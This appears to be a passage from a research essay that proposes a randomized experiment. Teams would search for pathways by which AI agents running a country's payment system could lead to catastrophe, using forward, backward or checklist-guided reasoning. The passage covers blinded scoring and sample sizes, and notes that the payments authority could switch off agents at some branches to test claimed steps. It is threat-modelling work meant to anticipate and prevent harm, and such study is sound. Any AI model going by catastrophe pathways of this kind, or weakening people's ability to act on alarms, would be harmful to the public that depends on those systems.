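Researchers could recruit people who know about AI, banking, public health or infrastructure and randomly assign them to teams of four. Every team would receive the same short briefing on the systems and institutions of the country whose AI agents move most of its money, without historical lessons or lists of dangers. One group of teams would start from hazards and reason forward. Another would start from a calm 2036, explain it, and ask what would happen if each explanation stopped being true. A third would reason forward with a checklist of protective processes, including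 "people able to act on alarms". The third group is needed because the earlier example of the missing clerk suggested that the benefit may come from a better model rather than from the direction of reasoning.

All the teams would have two hours and begin with 15 minutes of writing alone, so that no method gained an advantage from extra time or independent thought. Each would submit its pathways on the same form, which would ask for the hazard, the lost protection, the steps to catastrophe, the reason people could not recover, and the abilities AI needs at each step. An editor would remove wording that revealed the method.

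Judges who did not know each team's method would then score each pathway for novelty and plausibility. They would judge novelty against a list fixed before the experiment and drawn from the report by Bengio and colleagues and other inventories. A pathway would count only if it needed no AGI and scored well on both measures, so that a team could not win by inventing something original but absurd or by repeating a familiar danger. The researchers would publish these rules before collecting any data.

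The experiment would need about 36 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one successful pathway per team between two methods, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 pathways. With three methods, that means 108 teams of four, or 432 people. A smaller trial could compare individuals instead, but it would not show how the methods work in groups.

Each team could also review an existing scenario, such as the perfect storm, and mark the steps where people would probably resist or repair the damage. This would test whether backward reasoning rules out pathways. The judges would have to score the reasons as well as count the marks, because a team could mark every step out of optimism alone.

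If the backward teams did better than the ordinary forward teams but no better than those with the checklist, analysts could use the checklist instead. If the groups found the same number of pathways but different ones, reasoning in both directions would make sense.

High plausibility scores would not prove that a pathway was real, but the payments authority could test some of its steps. If a team claimed that banks could no longer make payments by hand, the authority could switch off the agents at a few branches for a day and see whether staff could still make them.
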